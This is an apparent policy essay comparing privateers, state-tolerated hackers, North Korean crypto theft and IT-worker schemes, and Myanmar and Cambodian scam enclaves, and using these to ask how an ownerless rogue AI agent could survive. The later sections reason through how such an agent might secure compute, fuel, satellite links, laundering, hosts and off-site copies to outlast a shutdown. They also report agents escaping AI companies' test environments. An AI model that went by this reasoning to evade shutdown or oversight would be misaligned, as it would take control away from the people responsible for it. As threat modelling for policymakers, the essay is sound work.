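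The Declaration of Paris abolished privateering in 1856, at the end of the Crimean War, as part of a bargain. During the war Britain and France had let neutral ships carry enemy goods, and neutral countries wanted to make this permanent. Britain asked for an end to privateering in return. According to Egloff, some of the British elite found privateering barbaric, but Britain also had the most to lose from it. It had an enormous merchant fleet to protect, and the United States could have turned its own merchant ships into raiders.

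Tabarrok and Nowrasteh put more weight on money and technology. Governments had become better at collecting taxes and could afford permanent navies, while merchant ships had become harder to convert into useful warships. The two explanations are compatible, because a state with a strong navy gives up little by banning privateers.

The United States, which had a small navy, refused to sign. Crawford, a naval historian, writes that it wanted any ban to come with a rule protecting all private property at sea. It dropped that condition when it entered the Second World War in December 1941, but it never formally gave up the right to license privateers.

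### Hackers close to a state

Egloff thinks states and hackers today resemble states and seafarers in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when governments were moving from privateers to professional navies. In his later book, *Semi-State Actors in Cybersecurity*, he uses "semi-state" for actors who have a close relationship with one state and sometimes advance its interests, but are not part of its organisation. Privateers were semi-state actors, and so were the great trading companies, which he compares with today's large technology companies.

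In a 2017 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that two FSB officers had paid and directed criminal hackers to break into Yahoo, the email provider. One of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, was already wanted in the United States. According to the indictment, he gave the officers access to accounts that interested them and also searched the stolen mail for credit card and gift card numbers for his own benefit. The alleged arrangement closely resembled privateering in that Belan got a share of the loot, but no prize court checked what he took.

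Tim Maurer, a researcher then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pays more attention to what the state does. In Maurer's *Cyber Mercenaries and the Crisis in Ukraine* (2018), he notes that many states outsource hacking with varying degrees of control. His book *Cyber Mercenaries*, which Lawfare reviewed, divides these relationships into three:

- **Delegation.** The state hires hackers, gives them instructions and supervises them closely. Maurer's main case is the private security contractors who work for US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking organisation.
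- **Orchestration.** The state gives hackers money, tools or encouragement but does not command each operation. Maurer discusses a US indictment of Iranian hackers. In that case, from 2016, prosecutors charged seven men at two private companies with flooding American banks' websites with traffic on behalf of the Iranian government. One of them also got into the control system of a small dam in New York State.
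- **Sanctioning.** The state knows what the hackers are doing, could stop them, and benefits from leaving them alone. The word means approval here, not punishment. In 2007 attackers disabled Estonian government, bank and news websites after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial, and Russia then refused Estonia's request for legal assistance.

Russia's treatment of ransomware groups is mostly sanctioning, though the favours that some groups do for the security services come closer to orchestration.

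### What a state gains and loses by delegating

In such relationships, economists call the party that wants something done the principal and the person or company that does it the agent, an older sense of the word than "AI agent". The principal usually delegates because the agent has skills that would be expensive to acquire, but it then loses oversight because it cannot see everything the agent does or knows.

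*Honing Cyber Attribution*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, argues that skill cannot fully explain why states use outside hackers. If military and intelligence agencies are the most capable, a government that delegates may get worse work, so it must have another reason. One likely reason is deniability, which *Projecting Power* (Mannan 2020), a review of Maurer's book, lists alongside avoiding international law and fighting when the public does not want war. Skill may still matter to a state whose own agencies are weak.

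A government that wants deniability has to give up some control. Orders, payments and progress reports help it supervise hackers, but they also leave evidence linking it to them. Privateering avoided this problem because it was public. A captain carried a letter of marque to show that he was licensed, and judges could compare his actions with its terms. A government that denies knowing a hacker can't easily take him to court for exceeding his instructions.

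Close supervision does not guarantee control either. Edward Snowden was working for an American contractor when he took a large collection of secret documents from the National Security Agency in 2013.

Foreign pressure can change how much control a government wants. Maurer thinks that heavy consequences would push states to control their hackers more tightly, while light ones would mostly lead the hackers to hide better.

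### American plans to license private hackers

American law allows companies to defend their own networks but forbids "hacking back", which typically means acting on someone else's network, as Lawfare explains. Since 2025 American politicians have proposed several ways to let private hackers do this.

In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*, which would let the president issue letters of marque against people involved in cybercrime. According to LegiPlex's summary, *US Federal House Bill HB4988* (2025), the bill would require a security bond, as Congress did in 1812. In July 2026 Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett introduced a similar bill, the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* (2026), in both chambers.

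The administration moved in the same direction. International Business Times UK's *'Hack Back:' New US Cyber Strategy Tells Private Firms to Respond Aggressively* reports that the administration, in its three-page strategy of March 2026, promised to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks but did not explicitly authorise hacking back.

On 12 August President Trump signed a memorandum that goes further, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It sets up a programme in which American companies can spy on foreign criminal groups' computers and disrupt or destroy them, under these conditions:

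- The government vets each company, signs a contract with it and reviews its place in the programme at least once a year.
- Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, review every operation and approve it in writing.
- The directors cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as a use of force under international law.
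- A company that finds it has gone beyond its approval, for example by hitting an American's computer, must stop and report it.
- The two departments may require a bond of at least $1 million.

In Maurer's terms, this is delegation. The published text provides for a licence and possibly a bond, but not for a prize court or a share of the loot. Instead, companies can make commercial agreements with private businesses and use information from those businesses to propose operations. A bank robbed by criminals could therefore hire a company, which would ask the government for permission to retaliate.

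The programme may target only groups that are neither part of a foreign government nor wholly under its direction. But officials must assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. The Yahoo case suggests that this assumption will sometimes be wrong, and an American company could then attack hackers whom a foreign intelligence service regards as its own. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reports warnings about escalation and blaming the wrong party.

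CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* finds that the memorandum leaves out details that will determine whether it works. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *A Case for Cyber Privateering* goes further and calls for "cyber corsairs" who would retaliate against attackers and deter them.

France has objected to private hacking back for years. Its 2018 cyber defence strategy strongly opposes letting companies retaliate, according to Techdirt's *France Says 'No' To Company Hack-Backs Following Online Attacks* (2018). France believes this would destabilise cyberspace, especially when the target is in another country. In November 2018 the French Foreign Ministry published the Paris Call, a declaration whose supporters agree to prevent companies from hacking back "for their own purposes or those of other non-State actors". Roussey (2026) argues in *A French Perspective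 on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations* that France considers private hack-backs unacceptable and thinks other countries should not allow them either.

The American government can reply that its companies will be acting for a state, and that the wording of the Paris Call does not cover this. That is a fair reading, though less convincing when a private customer has paid for the proposal. It also does not remove the risk to other countries. Criminals rent servers all over the world, so an attack on them may damage a machine in France, much as British privateers chasing French trade also seized Dutch ships.

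### What an AI agent would need from a licensing state

No state is known to have licensed an ownerless AI agent, so a comparison with privateers has to start with what such an agent would need. Privateers needed a home port, a court that made their loot legal to sell and, if they had exceeded their license, a pardon.

A ship could stay out of port for weeks, but an AI agent always needs a data centre. A host state's threat to cut the power is therefore stronger than a king's threat to close a port, unless the agent can move to another data centre. An agent that can move could leave much faster than the pirates who sailed from India to the Bahamas. Britain could also send warships to a pirate base, but other countries would find it much harder to reach a data centre in a state that won't cooperate.

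An agent can hold stolen cryptocurrency without a judge's ruling, but it may have trouble spending it. A host state could do some of what a prize court did by allowing its exchanges and data centres to accept the money. Unlike a prize court's ruling in 1812, that permission would have little effect abroad, so the agent would have to spend most of its money inside the host country and would become more dependent on it. Other states could increase the pressure by closing their markets to the agent, as Britain closed its colonies' markets to pirated goods.

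**A bond.** A host could also ask the agent for a deposit, since an agent can put cryptocurrency into an account that it does not control. The deposit would have to be large, because a privateer's owners stood to lose their ship (*K* in the formula), whereas an agent usually rents its hardware. If a court confiscated the machines, the agent would lose the use of them, but the financial loss would fall on their owner. The agent might also struggle to find two respectable people to guarantee its conduct.

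**A pardon** is the weakest lever. Pirates accepted pardons because they wanted to go home without being hanged, and neither reason applies to an AI agent. The nearest equivalent would be a promise to let the agent keep running, lawfully and under supervision. That might appeal to an agent that needs more time to finish a task, but only if it believed the state would not switch it off after it surrendered. A pardon would be more useful for the engineers and landlords who had helped the agent.

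Ending the arrangement without a credible pardon would be dangerous for the host, as the end of a war was for governments that had used privateers. An agent whose licence had expired would still have its skills and stolen passwords, and would still need to pay for electricity. The host could cut the power before announcing the end, an option governments did not have with ships at sea, but any copies abroad would keep running.

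## What does North Korea show about a state that lives by cybercrime?

North Korea employs cybercriminals itself, whereas Russia tolerates private ransomware groups and Britain once licensed privateers. North Korean military and intelligence agencies earn foreign currency by stealing cryptocurrency and by placing programmers in foreign companies under false names. An AI agent could in principle earn money in both ways.

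Most of the detailed evidence comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 countries that includes the United States, Japan and South Korea. They set it up in 2024 after Russia, as Newsday reported, vetoed the mandate of the UN experts who had previously monitored the sanctions. All 11 governments oppose North Korea's weapons programmes, and many of the group's claims rest on intelligence that outsiders cannot check. Still, 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) ranks the MSMT's main report among the most comprehensive overviews of the subject.

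### Stealing cryptocurrency

North Korea began stealing cryptocurrency around 2017, when UN sanctions over its nuclear and missile programmes were tightening and many exchanges had weak security. *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counts 100 thefts since then. The most productive hacking group, which investigators call TraderTraitor, belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's main foreign intelligence agency.

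In February 2025 TraderTraitor robbed Bybit, an exchange in Dubai. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) describes the steps:

1. A hacker, probably posing as a recruiter, sent a job test to a developer at Safe{Wallet}, whose software Bybit used to approve transfers. The test contained malicious code.
2. The code gave the hackers a way into Safe{Wallet}'s account with Amazon's cloud service.
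3. On 21 February they altered the web page on which Bybit's staff approved transfers. The staff thought they were approving a routine internal transfer, but they were handing over control of a "cold wallet", a store of cryptocurrency that normally stays offline.
4. The hackers took nearly $1.5 billion and moved it through a series of currencies and exchanges to hide where it came from.
5. Brokers bought the cryptocurrency for ordinary money. One in Hong Kong handled more than $100 million of it. By September 2025 the thieves had probably cashed out everything.

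None of this took much computing power. According to the MSMT, a broker in China usually keeps a cut of the money and pays the rest into bank accounts that North Koreans control, often under Chinese names.

The yearly totals vary greatly. Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) gives the 2025 figure below, which comes from the US State Department.

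| Period | Amount stolen | Largest theft | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | at least $1.19 billion | DMM Bitcoin, $308 million | MSMT |
| 2025 | more than $2 billion | Bybit, $1.46 billion | US State Department |
| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion | Binance, $6.36 billion | TRM Labs |

North Korean hackers took $643 million in the first half of 2026, according to TRM figures in Money.pl's *Korea Północna poluje na krypto. Skradziono setki milionów* (2026). Then, around 29 October, they robbed Binance, the world's largest exchange, and moved most of the money out in about 20 minutes. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea within days, Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Without the Binance theft, the 2026 total would be about $1 billion.

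North Korea cannot spend everything it steals. After the Binance theft, companies that issue dollar-linked cryptocurrencies and the council that oversees the Arbitrum network froze nearly $2.7 billion, about 40% of the loss. The thieves still held $2.4 billion in currencies that no issuer can freeze. North Korea also lives only partly by cybercrime. MSMT estimates that thefts brought in about a third of the country's foreign currency in 2024, before laundering costs, and arms sales to Russia were another large source.

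### Hiring out programmers

North Korea's second business is placing IT workers in foreign companies, usually as remote freelancers with invented or borrowed identities. MSMT estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 of these workers were abroad in early 2025. Most were in China, 150 to 300 were in Russia, and small teams worked from Laos and several African countries. Another 450 to 1,200 worked from North Korea itself. UN experts had put the number abroad at between 3,000 and 10,000 in 2023, so these counts are rough.

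A manager typically expects each worker to bring in at least $10,000 a month. MSMT estimates that the workers brought in $350 million to $800 million in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with its headcount. At $10,000 a month each, even 3,200 workers, the most its figures allow, would earn $384 million a year. Reaching $800 million would take about twice as many workers or twice the earnings per worker. MSMT calls its headcount conservative, and it may well be too low.

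Workers keep little of this money. About half usually goes to the organisation that runs the team, often a weapons ministry or an intelligence agency, and officials, superiors and partners take further cuts. Some workers keep 5% to 10%, and some have to pay in their own money. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), which covers all kinds of overseas labourers, finds that the state takes 80% to 90% of their wages. Even so, *Far from home* (Kim and Reddy, 2026) describes these postings as attractive to young North Koreans with technical skills, because few careers at home offer a chance to earn money.

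The workers depend on helpers in other countries. An American company that hires someone it believes lives in Texas may send a laptop to an address there. A helper receives it, keeps it switched on and installs software that lets the real worker control it from China. A house or office with many such machines is called a laptop farm. A North Korean team in Laos used computers in Ukraine in much the same way, and its Ukrainian helpers also supplied names for job applications. A worker using one of these identities probably earned more than €200,000 in a year from a European manufacturer.

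American police can reach people in the United States who help North Korean IT workers, but mostly cannot reach the workers themselves. In January 2025 prosecutors announced an indictment of two North Koreans living in China, two Americans and a Mexican. In October 2026 they charged 14 people with helping these workers get jobs, and officers arrested two people and seized 187 devices (Reddy, 2026, *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms*). Two weeks later the US Treasury sanctioned eight North Koreans and two Russians (Sokolin, 2026, *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals*). The scheme has also reached South Korea, where police have disclosed a suspected case for the first time (Park, 2026, *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm*).

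### What AI had changed by late 2026

North Korean workers use AI mainly to pose as someone else. They generate portraits of people who do not exist and use chatbots such as ChatGPT to help build false identities. One group left files exposed online that included CVs, self-introduction scripts and model answers to interview questions. In late 2024, one worker ran at least 12 personas across Europe and the United States. AI writing tools make it easier to run that many personas, because each needs its own correspondence.

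The hackers use AI for technical work too. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that North Korean users, some of them linked to a group that steals cryptocurrency, had asked its models to fix code and explain intrusion tools. TraderTraitor obtained accounts with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, a Chinese model. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the thieves made thousands of apparently automated transactions after the theft. Ordinary scripts can do that, so it is not evidence of an AI agent.

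These accounts describe people who use AI as a tool, and none describes an AI agent that holds a job by itself. In the autumn of 2026 American prosecutors were still charging the human helpers. But a company that cannot tell a programmer in the Chinese city of Dandong from one in the United States may not notice if software takes over the job.

### A business built on other countries' systems

North Korea provides its cybercrime operations with trained people, strict discipline and safety from arrest. They get most other things abroad, including employers, identities and cryptocurrency exchanges. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) lists China Unicom and Russia's TransTeleKom among the companies that have worked on the country's internet connections. It also counts at least 15 Chinese banks that North Korean launderers have used. An IT worker inside North Korea may earn about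 as much as one abroad, but relies more on foreign helpers, and police can disrupt those arrangements more easily.

The Munchables theft of March 2024 failed because the thieves had no quick way to move so much money. A developer at the online game Munchables, probably a North Korean, took $62.5 million in ether, a cryptocurrency. The fastest services for moving it to another network accepted only three ether at a time, and the official route had a 14-day wait. The thieves cashed out $6,220 and returned the rest the next day. North Korea could shelter them from arrest, but that did not help them move the money.

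Sanctions have not ended either business, largely because North Korea has little left to lose from more of them. The UN has already sanctioned most of the agencies involved, so another theft adds little to the expected loss from foreign penalties, which was *F* in the inequality for Russia's tolerance of ransomware groups. The Security Council also ordered all countries to send North Korean workers home by December 2019, but many countries did not comply. Members of the monitoring group gave China the names and bank details of several brokers, and China did not indicate that it had acted on the information.

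Pressure on the outside services that North Korea uses has hurt it more. Payment companies have closed workers' accounts and delayed or blocked their pay. In response, some workers switched to cryptocurrency, where issuers can freeze some coins but not others.

A rogue AI could run in one country while another protects it. North Korea has few advanced chips, but it could launder the AI's money and shelter its human helpers while the AI ran on rented machines elsewhere. Those machines would have no protection if the country hosting them cooperated with foreign police.

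### If agents replaced the workers

Suppose North Korea used AI agents it controlled in place of its IT workers. This would pay when

**compute + supervision + expected losses < the worker's share + the cost of housing and guarding the worker**

North Korea pays its workers so little that replacing them with AI agents would not save much in wages. A worker who brings in $10,000 a month and keeps 10% costs the state $1,000 in pay. If housing and guards cost another $500 (an invented figure), an agent that earned the same amount would save money only if it cost less than $1,500 a month. If the state also expected the agent to misdirect 5% of its earnings, that loss would take up $500 of the $1,500, leaving $1,000 for compute and supervision.

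The larger gain for North Korea would be in numbers. Programmers take years to train, but the state could make as many copies of a working AI agent as it could pay to run. It would not need visas, or host countries willing to ignore the Security Council. It would also not have to fear defections, which officers from the Ministry of State Security now try to deter by watching over some teams abroad. Outsiders would lose a source of information, since part of what they know comes from former workers.

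An AI agent can write code and answer messages, but much of the foreign network would still be needed because someone has to receive the laptop, pass an identity check and lend a bank account. Companies might also have less reason to pay a remote freelancer $10,000 a month if they can buy the same work from an AI provider.

The state would also have to supervise AI agents differently from human workers. A manager can threaten a worker, whose family is usually in North Korea, and the state closely controls whom workers abroad may meet. Neither method works on software. The state could instead limit what an agent is able to do, for instance by having employers pay into accounts that only state officers can open. This is practical for wages, which arrive slowly and in small amounts.

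An officer could not practically check each transfer in a theft like the one at Binance, where billions of dollars have to move in 20 minutes. To work at that speed, an AI agent would need the secret keys to the wallets, and whoever has the keys can spend the money. An agent that took the money for itself could buy compute in another country, and the state would have lost both the money and control of the agent.

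### Agents the state only profits from

AI agents that North Korean officers could switch off would be tools of the state. Other governments would know whom to hold responsible, though they already have trouble punishing North Korea. An agent with no owner would be more like a customer or business partner, and North Korea might take a fee from it without being able to stop it.

North Korean hackers already do business with criminals they do not control. One group, Moonstone Sleet, has rented ransomware from Qilin, a Russia-based gang, since February 2025. In 2024, North Korean hackers tried to sell stolen data to Stormous, a Russian-speaking group. At least one of those hackers was linked to Moonstone Sleet's own ransomware. An ownerless AI agent could pay to use North Korea's experienced network for turning cryptocurrency into ordinary money. If other states persuaded North Korea to end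 such a deal, the agent would lose a money launderer but could keep running.

North Korea would have particular reasons to be wary of an ownerless AI agent. By TRM Labs' count, it accounts for 85% of the value of cryptocurrency that hackers have stolen worldwide in 2026, and an independent agent would compete with it to rob the same exchanges. It also holds billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, which an agent skilled enough to rob Binance might be able to steal.

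## Can criminals or machines shelter where no government is in control?

The governments of Russia and North Korea control their territory, so they can decide whom to shelter. Some criminals instead work in enclaves where a militia has taken the government's place. The best known are in eastern Myanmar, along the border with Thailand, where armed groups rent land to gangs that run online scams. These gangs need electricity, internet connections and equipment from outside, as an AI agent would, and since 2025 other countries have tried to cut off all three.

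### Landlords and tenants

A scam compound is a group of offices and dormitories, usually walled, where hundreds or thousands of people run frauds by phone and computer. A worker typically poses as a friend or lover for weeks, then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. Many workers came for jobs that did not exist, and guards stop them from leaving. Investigators have identified people from at least 80 countries and territories in Southeast Asia's compounds, according to *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026).

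In Myanmar, crime groups often rent land from militias. One of these militias, the Karen Border Guard Force, now calls itself the Karen National Army. It grew out of a group that broke away from a rebel movement, the Karen National Union, in 1994 and then fought alongside the Myanmar army. In 2010 the army turned it into a border guard force under army command. The militia holds land near the border town of Myawaddy, where a Chinese businessman, She Zhijiang, built a casino city called Shwe Kokko in partnership with it. When the US Treasury sanctioned the militia in May 2025, it said the militia leases land to crime groups, sells them electricity and guards their compounds. The militia can therefore profit from fraud without having the skills to commit it.

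In Laos the best-known site is the Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone, which a casino operator runs on a 99-year lease from the government. Cambodia's government controls the whole country, and the compounds there grew up outside any enclave, in casinos, hotels and office blocks whose owners often had political connections. Jacob Sims, a Harvard fellow who studies crime in the region, called the result a "state-abetted scam economy" in Reuters' *Cambodia says no online scam compounds remain, experts skeptical* (2026). Cambodia therefore resembles Russia more than it resembles eastern Myanmar.

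In 2023 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated that scams in one unnamed country on the Mekong might bring in $7.5 billion to $12.5 billion, about half of that country's official GDP, according to The Diplomat's *UN Report Details Massive Scale of Southeast Asia’s ‘Scamdemic’* (2023). UNODC later estimated that East and Southeast Asia lost up to $37 billion to cyber fraud in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 was $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion, but that covers all scams and includes losses in Australia and New Zealand, so the industry has not necessarily tripled.

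The number of workers is also uncertain. The UN's migration agency estimates that there are up to 300,000 in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, according to *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (The Straits Times, 2026). UNICRI (2026), a UN crime research institute, reports at least 300,000.

### Cutting off the border compounds

Thailand sold electricity, fuel and internet access to much of the Myanmar side of the border. On 5 February 2025 it cut off all three at five points, including Myawaddy and Payathonzu, a town at Three Pagodas Pass further south. Ordinary residents lost their supply too.

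The compounds switched to diesel generators and satellite internet. The Star's *UN sounds alarm on scam expansion* (2025) reported that UNODC had noticed operators across the region replacing land lines with Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, sometimes because governments had shut illegal cross-border connections.

Thailand's cuts came while China was also demanding action, and the combined pressure had some effect. About 7,000 workers were freed in a crackdown that Beijing had pushed for, according to Dawn's *Asian scam centre crime gangs expanding worldwide*. But the Border Guard Force, the militia that was the compounds' landlord, carried out part of it. A photograph in Peck (2025), *Asian scam operations are hauling in $40 billion every year*, shows alleged scam workers sitting on the ground during the militia's operation on 26 February at KK Park, a large compound near Myawaddy.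 A prominent Thai opposition lawmaker was already warning that the campaign fell short, according to Ahmad (2025), *Thailand's Efforts to Dismantle Scam Compounds Near Myanmar Border Fall Short*.

In October 2025 the Myanmar army raided KK Park and announced that it had detained more than 2,000 people and seized 30 Starlink terminals. It later blew up many of the buildings. Two days after the announcement, SpaceX disclosed that it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. A satellite company could therefore disable far more terminals remotely than soldiers had seized in the raid. The gangs still wanted satellite equipment, though, and UNODC's 2026 report describes smugglers hiding it among ordinary cargo in the seas between Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines.

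The army also announced in July 2026 that it had demolished 69 buildings in Shwe Kokko. Residents interviewed for Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar’s Myawaddy Despite Junta’s Staged Crackdowns* said the demolitions were staged to protect the income of the army and its allied militia. They could not prove the motive, but scam operations continued nearby.

### How quickly the gangs moved

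Shwe Kokko's bosses had left once before. In late 2023, China pressed for the arrest of Chinese scammers in Myanmar, and a rebel offensive closed many scam centres in the north of the country. The bosses were back in Shwe Kokko by April 2024, according to Karen News' *Leaders of Chinese Cyber-Scam Central in Myanmar* (2024).

New buildings also go up quickly. After the Karen National Union cracked down on scammers in one village near Myawaddy, the scammers moved to another village, controlled by a rival militia. Construction there began around March 2026, and some buildings were ready about a month later, according to Karen News' *Telecom scam networks in Myawaddy Township preparing to resume operations after relocation* (2026).

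That rival militia, the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, then received warnings from the Myanmar army. From mid-July, gangs left one of the militia's areas for Payathonzu, according to Burma News International's *Telecom Scam Operations Relocate to Three Pagoda Pass Amid Crackdown Pressure*. In Shwe Kokko, the Karen National Army helped its tenants leave by hiring local vehicles at high prices and sending armed escorts, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Militia Relocating Chinese Scam Operations to KNU Territory Near Thai Border*. In November, DVB's *Exodus in Karen State's Shwe Kokko as Chinese-run cyber scams relocate* (2026) described gangs also leaving Shwe Kokko for Payathonzu. Payathonzu was one of the places where Thailand had cut the power in February 2025, so the cut had not permanently deterred gangs from going there.

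Cambodia began its own crackdown in July 2025. The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026) reports that Amnesty International counted 86 compounds there in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier. The government had intervened at only 24 of them, according to AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026). In late August the minister in charge said that no compounds remained, and that the authorities had acted against 624 sites and detained nearly 30,000 suspects. Yet CNA's *Cambodia says it shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds* (2026) puts the number in custody awaiting trial at just over 3,400.

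Many large compounds probably did close, since journalists have visited abandoned ones and Sims accepts that the disruption was real. But even the minister said the gangs had scattered into guesthouses, rented homes, vehicles and coffee shops.

Others went abroad. In October 2026 police in the Vietnamese province of Thanh Hoa charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese over romance scams that a group had run from a rented hotel since June, using equipment and data from Cambodia. The group hired no Vietnamese staff and avoided Vietnamese victims to escape police notice. Ngo Minh Hieu, an investigator in Vietnam, estimates that a 15-person operation there costs less than $4,000 to start (Le 2026, *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread*). Groups can buy scripts, stolen data and money laundering through Telegram channels, and can use second-hand phones.

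### The Prince Group, and why China got its chairman

Most bosses have escaped arrest. The main exception is Chen Zhi, a China-born adviser to Cambodian prime ministers and chairman of the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate with interests in property and banking. In October 2025 the United States and Britain sanctioned him and his company. American prosecutors charged him with fraud and money laundering and asked a court to forfeit about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion, which the US government already held. Britain froze property in London. The Prince Group denied wrongdoing. The Star's *Unmasked* (2026) reports that Chen's top associates also held significant assets in Singapore.

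Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026, but sent him to China. Chinese prosecutors have since added a charge of intentional injury, which can carry the death penalty (Zhang, 2026, *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury*). In June Cambodia handed over an associate, Liu Ren, whom Chinese police accuse of running gambling sites aimed at Chinese citizens (Zhang, 2026, *Top operative of China-born tycoon Chen Zhi extradited from Cambodia*). Thailand had sent She Zhijiang to China in November 2025, after holding him for three years.

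China had several advantages over the United States. Many of the bosses were born in China and had robbed people there, so China could easily defend its claim to try them. China also has an extradition treaty with Cambodia, which the United States does not, and is Cambodia's most important investor and lender. In Myanmar, it used its influence over the army and some of the rebels along the Chinese border to obtain tens of thousands of suspects from the north.

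Cambodian leaders may also have preferred to send Chen to China because a public trial in New York could have produced evidence about which officials protected him, and a Chinese court was less likely to publish it. This is a guess, but it fits the timing. Cambodia had tolerated Chen for years and gave him up three months after the sanctions, when protecting him had become riskier and the Americans wanted him too. American and British pressure probably helped China get him.

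China's success has not helped everyone equally. A US congressional commission argued in 2025 that the Chinese government mainly pursued gangs that robbed Chinese people, which gave other gangs a reason to rob Americans instead.

An AI agent has no nationality, so no country would have a claim to it like China's. The developer's home country or the country with the most victims might come closest. A handover would also achieve little, since a militia could surrender the machines and keep a copy of the weights. A foreign government would want proof that every copy was gone, which a video of soldiers blowing up a building would not provide.

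### What a machine would need in an enclave

No militia is known to have sheltered an AI agent. The closest precedent for sheltering the hardware comes from Libya, where in June 2023 authorities raided a cryptocurrency mine in militia-held territory and arrested 50 Chinese nationals. The newspaper Dawn reported that the mine had high-powered computers and heavy-duty cooling units. The specialised machines that mine Bitcoin cannot run AI models, but the case shows that people can power and cool racks of computers in militia-held territory, though authorities may still raid them.

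An agent would not need the large workforce or the large site that make scam compounds conspicuous. Trafficked workers have families and embassies that demand their release, and those who escape tell investigators what goes on inside. Much of the pressure on Myanmar and Cambodia began with these workers and their families. Satellite pictures also showed KK Park growing year by year. An agent would need only a few technicians, and a few racks of servers would fit in a single room.

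A rogue AI's equipment would be much harder to replace than a gang's. A gang that loses its phones can buy more in any market. A server with eight of the best AI chips costs several hundred thousand dollars, and export controls restrict who may buy one. (Weaker models can run on much cheaper machines.) The chips also need steadier power than a laptop with a battery, and someone has to bring spare parts across a border. Neighbouring countries can watch that border, and they can cut off one enclave far more easily than a whole country.

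Still, the compounds survived Thailand's cuts, and an agent with modest needs might do the same. The fuel it would need is easy to estimate, because a diesel generator burns roughly 0.3 litres for each kilowatt-hour:

**litres per day = kilowatts × 24 × 0.3**

An eight-chip server with its cooling might draw 15 kilowatts, which would take 108 litres of fuel a day, or about half an oil drum. Smugglers could supply that indefinitely, and even four such servers would need only two drums a day. A 10-megawatt data centre would burn 72,000 litres a day, or two large road tankers' worth, which border guards would be unlikely to overlook. A neighbour's fuel embargo could therefore keep an enclave from hosting a large population of agents, but it probably could not keep a small group from running there.

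The internet connection may be the weaker point. An agent exchanging text and code needs little bandwidth, so one satellite dish could be enough. But the satellite operator knows where its dishes are and can disable them, as SpaceX did. The agent could keep spare dishes registered under other names or run a cable to a nearby town with a working connection. Foreign governments would then have to find that link, which is harder to spot than thousands of dishes on the roofs of known compounds.

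The agent would also have to trust its landlord. The Karen National Army escorts its tenants to safety because they pay rent every month, and those with big compounds also pay for guards and electricity. A small group of servers would need little of either, so the agent would have to offer far more than the space was worth. Even then, a commander might make more by selling the chips. A human gang can hire its own gunmen or drive away, but an agent could only threaten to stop paying or rely on copies elsewhere.

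The militia also cannot promise that it will still hold the land next year. In September 2026, scam gangs south of Myawaddy moved deeper into militia territory because of fighting between the army and a rebel coalition, according to Burma News International's *Cyber Scam Operations Relocate to DKBA-Controlled Territory Amid Escalating Border Clashes*. Foreign governments might attack the servers, too. Some claim a right to use force against a threat that the local government is "unwilling or unable" to stop, and a militia can do little to protect a building from an air strike.

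## Would a hostile state host or use a rogue AI on purpose?

A government that discovers an ownerless AI agent on its territory has more choices than a militia that rents land to one. The militia can offer the agent little beyond a building and some guards, while the government also has engineers, courts, intelligence officers and often its own AI systems. No government has publicly faced this situation, so any account of what one would do has to start from its incentives.

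### What a host could do with the agent

Ignoring a rogue agent is the easiest option for a state. Officials don't have to look for it, and if a foreign government complains, they can truthfully answer that they know little about it. But they gain nothing from the agent and get no warning if it starts attacking local companies. They also can't keep claiming ignorance once a foreign government sends them the address of the data centre where it is running.

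A government that knows about the agent could tolerate it in return for money, stolen files and damage to rivals, much as Russia tolerates ransomware groups. It would then risk foreign penalties and be hosting an agent it could not arrest.

Alternatively, police could seize the servers and give them to the government's own engineers. If the weights are on the machines, the state gets a model that may be better than any it already has, and possibly the agent's tools and stolen passwords. The state could also take credit abroad for shutting the agent down without disclosing that it kept a copy. The main danger is that the copy escapes. Agents escaped from the test environments of several leading AI companies in the summer of 2026, and a ministry's laboratory would probably have less experience containing them. Copies of the agent in other countries might also retaliate.

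An intelligence service might try to get the agent to target rivals without taking command of it, for example by offering to pay for files from a particular foreign ministry. This is cheap, and the service doesn't have to carry out the break-in. But each offer leaves evidence of the service's involvement, and an agent that sells to one government may also sell to that government's enemies.

A government could also run its own attack agents and call them rogue if someone caught them, which would give it an excuse while it kept full control. The excuse works only if other governments believe that ownerless agents exist, and it becomes less believable each time the government uses it. The agents' behaviour might also reveal who controls them, for instance if they never attacked the home country or stopped as soon as peace talks began.

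### Registering the agent as a business

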